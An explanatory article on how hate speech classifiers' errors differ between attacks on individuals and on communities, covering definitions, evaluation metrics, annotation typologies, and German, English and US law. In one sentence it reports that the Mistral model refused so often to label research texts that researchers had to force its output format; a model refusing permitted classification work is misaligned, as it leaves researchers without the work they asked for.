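# Hate aimed at communities and hate aimed at individuals: how classifiers' errors differ by target

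## Hate speech classifiers and how their errors are counted

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels texts, in the simplest case as "hateful" or "not hateful". Social media companies use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large for people to read. Developers normally test a classifier on texts that people have already labelled and report a single score, such as the share of hateful texts it finds. But some of those hateful texts insult one named person and others attack everyone of a certain religion, and a classifier can score well overall while missing many of one kind.

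### Hate speech and its neighbours

Hate speech has no generally accepted definition. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* uses the term for communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of who they are, for instance their religion, ethnicity or gender. International human rights law still has no universal definition, according to the same page.

Companies write their own definitions of hate speech. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, which are traits for which a law or policy forbids attacking people. Meta lists ten, including race, religion, sex, disability, caste and serious illness. The policy protects people but mostly allows attacks on concepts and institutions, so "Muslims are vermin" breaks it while "Islam is nonsense" ordinarily does not.

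Offensive language is a wider category that includes swearing, vulgarity and insults, whether or not they relate to identity. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing words from a public list of hate terms and had crowd workers sort them. Of the 24,802 labeled tweets, a majority of coders classed 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hate speech. A rude word is weak evidence of hate because people also quote rap lyrics and trade slurs while playing video games.

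A personal attack targets an individual, and the victim's identity need not be the motive, as Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack or harassment. The possible answers distinguished between attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party and quoted attacks, but did not mention race, religion or any other trait.

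Harassment is an even vaguer term, and *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) finds no commonly accepted definition. Most definitions combine unwanted electronic contact with a hostile or degrading environment that violates a person's dignity. Researchers usually judge harassment from the perspective of the victim or an onlooker because the sender's intent is hard to confirm. Cyberbullying also requires repetition and an imbalance of power, so one post is not enough to establish it. Meta covers both in a separate policy, *Bullying and harassment*, which prohibits repeated unwanted contact, among many other things, and gives private individuals more protection than public figures.

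*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cyberbullying from hate speech partly by target, since cyberbullying singles out one victim and hate speech attacks groups. This is only a tendency, because the United Nations and Meta both include attacks on a single person in their definitions of hate speech. "Anna is an idiot" is a personal attack. "Anna is vermin, like every other Catholic" also attacks Anna, but for her religion, and most definitions would count it as hate speech.

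Two classifiers with the same score may have learned to detect rather different things, because definitions of hate speech vary. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions into 14 building blocks. Four make up a minimal definition: a form of communication, malevolent content, a target (group or individual), and a characteristic shared by the group's members that motivates the attack. Without the shared characteristic, the definition describes offensive language. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examines 135 datasets and finds that 17% give no definition, 53% adopt an earlier one and 30% write their own.

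### Two ways to turn a text into a label

The two kinds of classifier now in common use both start from a language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of a language by predicting words in a large body of text. They differ in how the model learns what counts as hate.

Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by taking an existing model, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and training it further on thousands of texts labeled by people. The model splits a post into word pieces and turns them into numbers, and a small added layer computes a score for each possible label. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks the most probable label, or compares the probability of "hateful" with a threshold such as 0.5. During training, an algorithm measures the difference between the probabilities and the human labels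 and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. Wulczyn and colleagues, whose classifier was a simpler model with the same last step, chose a threshold that balanced these two effects. They also compared two ways of using the human labels, about ten for each comment. The usual method keeps only the majority verdict, while the alternative keeps the full split, such as seven votes for "attack" and three against. The model trained on the full split predicted the majority verdict better than the model trained only on majority verdicts.

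A fine-tuned classifier learns what counts as hate in one dataset, along with the wording common in it, and may perform worse on other datasets. Yin and Zubiaga review experiments in which models lost more than 30 points out of 100 when researchers tested them on a different Twitter dataset. Fine-tuned BERT lost between 2 and 30 points.

The alternative is to ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots. The user writes a prompt containing an instruction, the post and usually the permitted answers, and a program extracts the label from the model's reply. One prompt in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, contains short definitions of hate, abuse and neutral language, followed by a tweet and the question of which definition applies. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt has no labelled examples and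 few-shot when it has a handful. Examples can help a lot. In *From BERT to Qwen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025), adding eight examples raised the F1 score (explained below) of a very small version of Google's Gemma 3 by 0.15 to 0.20.

Prompting an LLM to classify hate speech needs no training data, but the prompt's wording affects its errors. Melis and colleagues tested three LLMs with definitions of varying detail. A fuller definition sometimes made a model miss less hate and sometimes mainly made it flag fewer harmless posts, depending on the model and the dataset. One of the three, Mistral, refused to answer so often that the researchers had to force its output into a fixed format.

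Fine-tuning and prompting can both be used with the same families of models. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes zero-shot prompting as a common way of using LLMs for moderation in practice, and it also fine-tunes models with up to 27 billion parameters on labelled hate speech. Below, "fine-tuned" and "prompted" describe a model's setup for the task.

Industry is moving towards LLMs for content moderation. Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 83 papers that used the service as a baseline and 140 that used it to measure or filter toxic text. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing enforcement tools built on LLMs. In *Respecting Human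 Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asks for evidence on how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a Meta statement that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Employees speaking anonymously to *The Guardian* said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be true, because systems that make fewer mistakes on average can still make more on some kinds of post.

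### Counting right and wrong answers

Evaluation starts with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's labels with the human ones. With two possible labels, the table has four cells.

| | Classifier's label: hateful | Classifier's label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **Human label: hateful** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| **Human label: not hateful** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

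The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds.
- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share that it misses. It always equals 1 − recall.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.
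- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. A classifier that flags every post has perfect recall, but its poor precision lowers its F1.

With several classes, for example hateful, offensive and neither, there are two common ways to arrive at one number. Macro averaging computes the measure for each class and takes the plain mean, so that with K classes macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class K) / K. A rare class then weighs as much as a common one. Micro averaging first adds up the counts of all classes and computes the measure once from the totals:

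- Micro-precision = sum of TP / (sum of TP + sum of FP)
- Micro-recall = sum of TP / (sum of TP + sum of FN)

Micro-F1 combines these two using the F1 formula above, and common classes dominate it. If every text has exactly one label and the sum includes all classes, micro-F1 equals accuracy, the share of texts the classifier labels correctly.

These choices can greatly change how well a classifier appears to perform. Davidson and colleagues' best model had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate class alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It missed almost four in ten hateful tweets, which barely lowered the overall score because hate made up so little of the data. Newer models can have the same problem. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reached an accuracy of 0.757 on the Hate Corpus dataset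 but a macro-F1 of only 0.483. Accuracy far above macro-F1 suggests that a model does much worse on some classes than on others. On posts from Gab and Reddit, the same model's accuracy and macro-F1 were nearly equal, at 0.919 and 0.912.

### A worked example with 100 hateful posts

Averaging by class still groups all hateful posts together, whether they target individuals or communities. In an invented test set of 100 hateful posts, 60 attack individuals and 40 attack communities. A classifier catches 54 of the posts against individuals and 24 of those against communities.

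| Target | Hateful posts | Caught | Missed | Recall | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% | 10% |
| Communities | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 78 | 22 | 78% | 22% |

Suppose the test set also has 900 harmless posts and the classifier wrongly flags 45 of them. The false-positive rate is 45/900, or 5%, and precision is 78/123, or about 63%. F1 is 0.70 for the hate class, and macro-F1 over the two labels is 0.83. Accuracy is 93.3%, only 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a program that never flagged anything.

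The classifier misses hate against communities four times as often as hate against individuals, but none of these figures shows this. Finding the difference requires target-wise error analysis, which means recording the target of each hateful post and computing recall separately for each kind of target. The analysis uses the same formula for recall and adds only one column to the data. It also shows developers where to improve the classifier, since attacks on communities account for 16 of the 22 misses but only 40% of the hateful posts.

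The breakdown also shows a weakness of the overall figure, which depends on the mix of targets in the test set. Overall recall is the average of the recalls for each target, weighted by that target's share of the posts: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. The same classifier would have scored 87% if 90 of the 100 posts had attacked individuals, and 63% if 90 had attacked communities. A developer could therefore raise the score by nine points without improving the classifier, just by collecting different posts. A platform where most hate attacks communities should expect worse results than the published 78%.

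False positives cannot be sorted by target, because a harmless post attacks nobody. But a harmless post may mention a group, as in "my mosque is holding a bake sale", so analysts can check whether the classifier flags harmless posts that mention Muslims more often than harmless posts that mention Christians. This is a comparison by identity group, meaning people who share a protected characteristic, and it needs its own measures.

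An evaluation can check whether a classifier fails more often on one kind of target (an individual, an organization or a community) and whether it fails more often for particular identity groups, either by missing abuse against them or by flagging harmless talk about them. The results can differ, since a classifier might find 80% of hate against individuals and 80% of hate against communities and still miss most of the abuse that disabled people receive. Published evaluations often leave out such checks. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 35.7% fully reported any analysis of fairness or bias.

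## What it means for hate to be aimed at a person or at a community

In research on hate speech, "target" can mean either the party that a text attacks, such as one person, a charity or Catholics in general, or the trait that the text attacks them for, such as religion. The target of "Anna is vermin, like every other Catholic" could reasonably be labelled "an individual" or "religion", and published datasets use both kinds of label.

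### Whom a text attacks, and on what ground

Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, ran into this problem when they compared the labels of 18 English-language datasets. Some datasets use "target" for what others call the "topic", "theme" or "domain". They also criticize a 2018 taxonomy that lists "specific person" as a target alongside racism, religion and the media. If annotators can pick only one item from such a list, they cannot record that an attack is both racist and aimed at a specific person.

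Two separate terms avoid the problem. The attacked party is the person, organization or group that a text attacks. The ground of the attack is the reason the text gives or implies for it, such as the party's religion or something it did. Leaving organizations aside for now, there are four combinations:

| | Ground: identity | Ground: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked party: one person** | "Anna can't be trusted, she's Catholic." | "Anna can't be trusted, she lost the keys twice." |
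| **Attacked party: a group** | "Catholics can't be trusted." | "Estate agents can't be trusted." |

Most definitions of hate speech cover both examples in the identity column, or at least harsher versions of them. They differ much more on the other column. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, limits hate speech to abuse of protected groups, or of their members because they belong to the group. It therefore labels "You make me sick" and "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection of Arabic memes, likewise treats an insulting meme as not hateful if it targets no protected category. Davidson and colleagues used a looser definition in 2017. It includes hatred towards a "targeted group" but doesn't specify which groups count, so artists could qualify.

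Classifiers also differ in how often they correctly leave insults to individuals unflagged. Among the four models that *HateCheck* tested, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 100%. For abuse of professions and other unprotected groups, it ranged from 35.5% to 98.4%.

Melis and colleagues consider calling a named politician the dumbest in the country only offensive language, because the insult is not based on a shared characteristic. A slur can both identify the person under attack and give the reason for despising them in a single word.

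In their prompting tests on the *HateCheck* sentences, adding the ground to the definition raised the macro-F1 of Meta's Llama 3 from 0.776 to 0.800, while Google's Flan-T5 gained half a point and Mistral's score fell slightly. Adding that an individual victim must be, or be thought to be, a member of the group raised Flan-T5's score from 0.749 to 0.763 and hardly changed Llama 3's. These effects are small, and Llama 3's highest score, 0.848, came with no definition. The researchers suspect that the test sentences were in its training data.

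Individual-targeted hate here means hateful or abusive text that attacks a specific person. It covers both examples in the top row of the table, because many datasets put them under one label. Community-targeted hate is narrower because it must attack a group of people who share a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. The two categories therefore often differ in the ground for the attack as well as in who is attacked. If a classifier finds more individual-targeted hate, that might be because ordinary insults are easier to spot than bigotry.

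### Directed and generalized abuse

Many later studies build on a typology that Waseem, Davidson and colleagues proposed in *Understanding Abuse* (2017). They drew it up because researchers were giving contradictory labels to similar messages. The typology classifies abuse by whether it is directed towards "a specific individual or entity" or towards "a generalized group", and by whether it is explicit or implicit.

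Directed abuse names someone, tags a username or uses a pronoun such as "you". Generalized abuse refers to a whole category of people, such as everyone of a certain ethnicity or sexual orientation. Directed abuse can also target an organization or a specific group, so abuse of one club is directed even though the club has many members. The typology also counts trolling as directed abuse, aimed at an online community.

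Explicit abuse contains plainly abusive words, such as slurs. Implicit abuse depends on sarcasm, coded words or context. Asking a boy called Brendan which beauty salon he visited is directed and implicit. The remark "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" is generalized and implicit, because it refers to an ethnic group without naming it.

Waseem and colleagues expected classifiers to need different clues for the two kinds of target. To recognize directed abuse, a classifier has to identify whom the text addresses, using names, mentions and pronouns. Generalized abuse uses different words for different groups, such as trans people and Latin Americans. If Waseem and colleagues are right, a classifier could learn to recognize directed abuse well and still miss much generalized abuse. They offered this view as advice on building classifiers and did not test it experimentally.

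The typology does not classify attacks by their basis, such as race or appearance. One of its examples, which directs racial and homophobic slurs at a single user, falls in the same category as an insult about someone's looks.

In *Hate Lingo*, ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) apply the typology only to hate speech, which they define as a serious attack based on a protected characteristic. Directed hate is "hate language towards a specific individual or entity", and generalized hate is aimed at a general group of people "who share a common protected characteristic".

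To find directed hate, the researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets from January 2016 to July 2017 for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. They kept tweets that Perspective API scored above 0.8 for toxicity and above 0.5 for attacking another commenter. From these, they kept only tweets that both tagged an account and contained "you" or a variant of it, which left 28,318. The generalized tweets came from hashtags, a campaign website and earlier datasets. In total, the researchers compared 29,086 directed tweets with 2,543 generalized ones and 85,000 random tweets.

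They measured the language with LIWC, a program that scores a text by counting words in psychological categories. These were some of the mean scores:

| LIWC category | Directed hate | Generalized hate | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Informal language | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Analytical thinking | 43.9 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| Clout (a tone of power and influence) | 70.7 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
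| Death | 0.34 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Generalized hate also contained "they" almost three times as often as "we", and more words about killing, religion and large quantities, such as "exterminate" and "million".

Some of these differences probably come from how the researchers collected the tweets. Nearly all the directed tweets had passed a filter for toxicity and for the word "you", so we would expect them to sound angry and personal. The generalized tweets did not have to pass that filter. Religion accounts for 57% of them, but the counts imply that at least about half of all the generalized tweets are religious tweets from a single dataset published in 2016. The numbers are useful as history, and they show that the two kinds of hate can give a classifier very different text. But they are weak evidence of how people on Twitter generally expressed hate at the time, and weaker evidence of how they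 do so now.

A companion paper, *Peer to Peer Hate* (ElSherief, Nilizadeh and colleagues, 2018), covers only directed hate. It defines a hate tweet as an explicit, directed tweet that uses one or more hate terms against the holder of a Twitter account. The researchers found 27,330 such tweets against 22,857 accounts. The attacked accounts were more prominent than random accounts: 12% were verified by Twitter, compared with 0.3%, and they had a median of 857 followers, compared with 93. One account received 449 of the tweets.

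This definition applies whether or not the victim belongs to the group that the slur refers to, and whether or not identity had anything to do with the quarrel. That matters because four gender-related terms were enough to find 52% of the accounts that sent hate tweets. A survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) uses a gendered insult to one person as its example of offensive language that is *not* hate speech. Under that instruction, a lot of the 2018 data might no longer count as hate. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) describes directed hate as hate towards an individual "as a representative of a group", which is stricter than anything in the original typology.

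### Evidence that links an attack to a group

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hate Speech Criteria* that hate speech differs from other abuse in having a clear link to the victim's real or presumed membership of a group. The victim must be attacked because of that membership. In their example, "They should lock you up!" is threatening but refers to no group, so it would not be hate speech even if the recipient belonged to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech.

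The link has to be visible in the text. At least one of these must be present:

- a stereotype about the group
- a characteristic of the group, which can simply be its name
- a slur for the group

Annotators may use earlier messages in the thread if their task allows it, but they still need direct evidence, which can be subtle. One tweet about a train accident asked whether the drivers had certain stereotypical names and added a hashtag about the refugee crisis. Khurana and colleagues count this tweet as hate speech, although it contains no slur.

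They also ask researchers to decide which groups count, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether the speaker's identity matters and how severe the likely consequences must be. Each project can answer these questions to suit its purpose, but it must keep the link to a group. The same researchers reviewed 20 English datasets and found that the definitions in 14 of them do not specify what kind of reference to a group a text must contain.

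Generalized abuse, as Waseem and colleagues define it, would usually pass this test, while directed abuse passes only if the text contains the evidence. The test fixes the main gap in the 2017 typology but leaves out attacks whose motive doesn't appear in the text. Suppose a man sends "They should lock you up!" to fifty politicians, all of them women. His choice of victims suggests a motive, but each message on its own would fail the test, and a classifier that processes one message at a time could not detect the pattern.

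### A taxonomy that counts any collective as a group

The 2025 taxonomy by Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues has separate fields for the two questions. The "target" field records whether the abuse is directed at an individual or a group. An individual must be identifiable by name, username or position, and a further label records whether that person wrote the post under discussion. A group is any set of people with something in common, including a profession or an ideology. Which characteristic they share "is not important" for this field.

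That characteristic belongs in the "theme" field, which covers religion, race, gender and disability but also profession, politics and economic status. A text can have several themes, so abuse of East Asian women can be recorded under both race and gender.

This definition separates who is attacked from the basis of the attack more clearly than the others discussed here, but its "group" category covers much more than identity groups. A recall figure for group-directed abuse would combine recall on hatred of Muslims with recall on insults to bankers unless the analyst also sorted the texts by theme.

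The researchers exclude abuse of beliefs, countries and ideologies, which they treat as directed at a concept, because people need room to criticize ideas. They put organizations in the same category, so they discarded one dataset's labels for abuse of the World Health Organization, McDonald's and the US government. Comparing errors for individuals, organizations and communities therefore requires another scheme.

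### Two senses of "directed"

Researchers who study memes have used "directed" differently. Bhandari, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisHateMM*, collected 4,723 images containing text about the Russia-Ukraine war. They call hate directed if it is aimed at a particular organization, community or individual. Undirected hate has no specific target and attacks an abstract topic, such as war or capitalism, or a vague "they" or "you". Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, use "undirected" in the same sense for images about the LGBTQ+ movement.

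So for Waseem and colleagues "directed" means aimed at someone or something specific, whereas in the meme datasets it means having any identifiable target at all. Their labels can differ for the same words:

| Text | Waseem and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna is a crook" | directed | directed (individual) |
| "NATO is a gang of crooks" | directed | directed (organization) |
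| "Russians are crooks" | generalized | directed (community) |
| "You are all sheep", on a meme with no addressee | directed, going by the pronoun | undirected |
| "Capitalism is a disease" | neither | undirected |

Of the 2,428 images that Bhandari and colleagues label as directed hate, 417 attack communities. Most of these would count as generalized abuse in the 2017 typology, so "directed hate" covers different things in the two traditions.

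In the 2018 Twitter data, hate had to include the pronoun "you" to count as directed, while in the meme datasets an ambiguous "you" is a sign of undirected hate. Both choices make sense, because a tweet that tags an account usually has an addressee, but a meme may reach thousands of strangers and its "you" could be anybody.

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues add to the confusion with a field called "directness", which records whether abuse is explicit or implicit. This is the other question in the 2017 typology, and it is separate from whom the text attacks.

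The meme datasets also include organizations again as a type of target. Bhandari and colleagues define an organization as a structured group with clear leadership, a specific goal and a defined membership, like the United Nations or the Republican Party. They define a community as a group that has something in common, such as a place, a culture or an interest, but no clear leadership and only a loose membership. Their examples are Russians, Ukrainians and liberals. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (2021) also counts groups with professional ties as communities, and has a fourth category, society, for memes that harm the general public by promoting conspiracies or hate crimes. Annotation guidelines build on such definitions, and small differences in wording can change the labels of many texts.

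### Six hard cases

The next table applies five definitions to six texts. Some answers come directly from the papers. The rest are based on the definitions' wording, so other readers might decide a few of those differently.

| Text | Waseem and colleagues | ElSherief and colleagues | Khurana and colleagues | Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racial slur in a reply to one user | directed | directed hate | hate | individual; race | individual |
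| "Women like you ruin everything" | directed, but names a category | directed hate, or both kinds | hate | individual; gender | undirected or community |
| "Senator Khan is a Muslim, so she can't be trusted" | directed | directed hate | hate | individual; religion | individual |
| "That Catholic charity is full of crooks, like all of them" | directed | unclear | hate, because of "like all of them" | left out, or group; religion | organization |
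| "Someone should hurt that woman" | directed | not hate | unclear | individual, if context identifies her | individual or undirected |
| "Artists are parasites to our society" | generalized | not hate | not hate, unless the project includes professions | group; profession | community |

The slur is the easy case because all five definitions can treat the user as the attacked party, and three also consider the ground for the attack. Khurana and colleagues write of *presumed* membership because the sender may be wrong about the user's race. Without that word, their definition would miss a racist insult sent to someone who isn't of the race it targets.

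"Women like you" is harder to classify because it attacks one person and also says something about women. Some schemes make annotators choose between an individual and a group. Choosing "individual" leaves out the sexism unless a separate field records what the attack is based on, while choosing "community" leaves out the person addressed. Language models can also mistake such a post for a private quarrel.

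Senator Khan is clearly the target, but the typology of Bhandari and colleagues records her only as an "individual." Their guidelines count personal attacks and slander as hate, so a meme accusing her of lying about taxes could get the same label as one attacking her religion. High recall on individuals in that dataset would therefore not show that a classifier recognizes religious hatred of individuals.

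The approaches disagree most about the charity. Meta's leniency towards attacks on institutions lets people criticize churches and charities that have done something wrong, but someone who wants to insult Catholics can easily insult a Catholic charity instead. The 2017 typology classes the target only as an entity, and the 2025 taxonomy may discard the text. The approach of Khurana and colleagues works best, since "like all of them" is evidence that the writer means Catholics in general. Without those words, the text would be an accusation against one charity. The researchers admit that the distinction is sometimes hard to make. Dutch law protects believers but leaves ample room for attacks on religions, yet they think #BanIslam can clearly harm Muslims.

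In "Someone should hurt that woman", the word "woman" may only identify the person, as "that driver" would. *HateCheck* labels a similar threat, "I will hurt you", as non-hateful. Yet a mechanical reading of the criteria by Khurana and colleagues could make the sentence hate speech, because it names a group and says something violent. Their own principle suggests otherwise, since nothing indicates that the speaker wants to hurt her *because* she is a woman. A classifier that has learned to react to identity terms could also mislabel the sentence as hate speech. A threat labelled "not hate" can still be harmful, and this one may be far more urgent than anything else in the table.

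The Twitter study has a different problem with this sentence and the one about the senator. Its category definitions handle both reasonably well, but its data collection method would miss them because neither text tags an account, says "you" or contains a slur. A classifier trained on that dataset therefore learns a narrower concept than the one the study defines.

Whether the insult to artists counts as hate depends more on policy than on the sentence itself. A company may want to remove all dehumanizing language, or only attacks on protected characteristics. Either policy can work, but evaluators have to state which one they used, because a classifier that doesn't flag the sentence will be marked wrong in a dataset labeled under the first policy and right in one labeled under the second.

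Most of these disagreements become manageable if annotators record the attacked party separately from the ground for the attack, and can name more than one attacked party. "Women like you" then attacks both a person and a group, with gender as the ground. The senator is a person attacked for her religion, and the artists are a group attacked for their profession. For the charity, annotators would record an organization and a community, with religion as the ground. "That woman" still needs judgement, and annotators should leave the ground blank unless the rest of the conversation supplies one.

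## Why the target changes what moderators should do

Labelling who each attack targets and on what ground takes time, which is wasted unless moderators act differently depending on the label. The argument for doing so is that attacks on a person and attacks on a community do different harm, break different rules, require different evidence to judge, and call for different measures afterwards. A platform that deleted every nasty post would hardly need the distinction, but the large platforms allow many such posts and have penalties besides deletion.

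### Harm to a reader and harm to a group's standing

Someone who reads a message calling them vermin suffers directly. *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), by the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, draws on victims' accounts and describes fear, a racing pulse, nightmares and post-traumatic stress. Some victims gave up jobs or moved house to get away from the messages. These accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how common severe harm is. The harm depends largely on whether the victim reads the message, whether the sender knows where they live, and how many such messages they have already received that day.

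Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that a public post such as "Catholics are vermin" does harm even if it never upsets any particular Catholic. In his account, everyone in a decent society has dignity, a basic standing that lets them shop, work and send their children to school without first having to win acceptance. People can rely on this standing only if they can see that others accept it, and nearly everyone helps provide that assurance, mostly by behaving normally. Public hate weakens the assurance by showing members of the group that they can't count on their standing and showing bigots that others share their views. Because of this harm, not hurt feelings, Waldron defends laws against group defamation, meaning public statements that deny a whole group its standing.

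In *Hate Speech and Democratic Citizenship* (2016), Eric Heinze, another legal scholar, rejects such laws for stable and prosperous democracies. He argues that these countries can protect minorities through policing, education and laws against discrimination, and that nobody has shown that banning hateful opinions makes minorities safer there. He also argues that a ban shuts some citizens out of public debate. But he accepts laws against stalking and harassment, where the speaker singles out a person.

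The dispute is largely about evidence. Waldron's mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to measure how much a poster or a post lowers anyone's standing, especially where a group faces discrimination for many other reasons. Heinze's point about citizenship is weaker when applied to a private platform, which can delete a post without punishing anyone, but his doubt about the evidence applies to platforms as well as governments. The premise that the harms differ is sound, but the harm to individuals is much better documented than the harm to a group's standing.

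Waldron's account also suggests that when a post attacks a community, moderators should care about how visible it is and how long it stays up. When a post attacks one person, they should care more about whether it reaches that person.

### Laws that protect persons and laws that protect groups

Germany has both kinds of law. Section 185 of its *Criminal Code* (translated by Michael Bohlander and Ute Reusch, 2021) makes it a crime to insult someone. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or two if the insult is public, according to the text quoted in The Left Berlin's *Inciting Hatred and Slinging Insults*. The insult can concern the victim's identity but doesn't have to. Courts can punish hate speech against one person as an insult, as Brugger notes in *The Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law (Part II)*.

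It is much harder to insult an individual by insulting a large group. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in 1995, in cases about the slogan "Soldiers are murderers", that the larger a group is, the less a remark about it affects any one member.

Section 130 covers inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups or other parts of the population, calling for violence against them, and attacking their human dignity. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. The act must be capable of disturbing the public peace, so a private email will often fall outside the section.

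That left a gap, which parliament closed in 2021 with section 192a. Suppose someone emails a Jewish man a tirade about Jews that doesn't mention him. Neither of the older offences fits well, because the email is neither public nor about him in particular. Section 192a makes it a crime to send such material, unasked, to a member of one of the groups it lists, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine. The material must be capable of violating human dignity by vilifying either a group or an individual for belonging to it. The list includes groups defined by religion, ethnic origin, disability or sexual orientation, but not by sex, so the section does not cover a tirade about women.

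The procedure differs too. Prosecutors normally need a request from the victim to pursue an insult (section 194), but not to pursue incitement (section 130). Under section 192a, they need a request unless they see a special public interest in acting without one. Section 188 gives politicians extra protection, with up to three years in prison for insults that could seriously hamper their public work.

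In *Germany Responding to ‘hate speech’* (2018), which predates section 192a, the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19 objects that the German code has no threshold test for hate speech and that higher courts have often contradicted each other in similar cases. If judges can't agree on the threshold, it is unrealistic to expect a classifier to settle it.

England and Wales also have both kinds of law, but separate them differently. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two incidents. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison. For the same offence against one victim, the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 raises the maximum to two years if the offender shows hostility based on the victim's real or presumed race or religion.

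Stirring up hatred against a group is a separate crime under the Public Order Act 1986, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. For race, section 18 covers threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended or likely to stir up hatred. For religion and sexual orientation, section 29B covers only threatening words, and the speaker must intend to stir up hatred. No victim has to complain, but the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution.

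In the United States, the law protects individuals against threats but gives groups almost no protection from hateful speech. Under 18 U.S.C. § 875(c), anyone who sends a threat across state lines to injure another person can be imprisoned for up to five years. General advocacy of violence is much harder to punish, because the Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the speaker must be trying to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. The court upheld an Illinois law against group libel in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), a decision that Waldron defends, but later rulings have left it with little force.

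In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a statement from the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, welcoming federal charges against a man in North Dakota. Prosecutors accuse him of making anti-Muslim death threats on social media against three politicians, including New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Under American law, he would have been much harder to prosecute if he had written only that somebody should kill Muslims, without naming anyone.

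### Who reports, what they must show and what happens next

Meta's policies on hateful conduct and on bullying and harassment differ partly in whose reports Meta acts on. Anyone can report an attack on a religious group. For some kinds of bullying, Meta acts only if the person attacked makes the report, because an outsider can't tell an insult from a joke between friends. X accepts reports from anyone, but says in its rules that it sometimes needs to hear from the person attacked.

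The target matters more when a platform relies on users to report hate. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use automated scanning mainly for illegal and severe violations and wait for a report before acting on less severe ones. People usually notice attacks on themselves, but no particular person is responsible for reporting an attack on a community.

A user's report may also achieve very little. Platforms removed about 19% of the antisemitic content that users had flagged and 18% of the content that nobody had flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*. The two sets of posts may have differed in severity, so these figures don't prove that flagging is useless, but they suggest that platforms can't rely on user reports to catch most community-targeted hate.

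Meta's bullying rules protect public figures less than other people so that users can criticize them harshly. The company still removes severe attacks on public figures, and some lesser ones if the post tags the person. Its hateful conduct policy has no general exception for public figures, so a racist attack on a senator can violate it even if an ordinary insult to the same senator would be allowed. Section 188 of Germany's criminal code, however, gives politicians more protection from insults than other people have.

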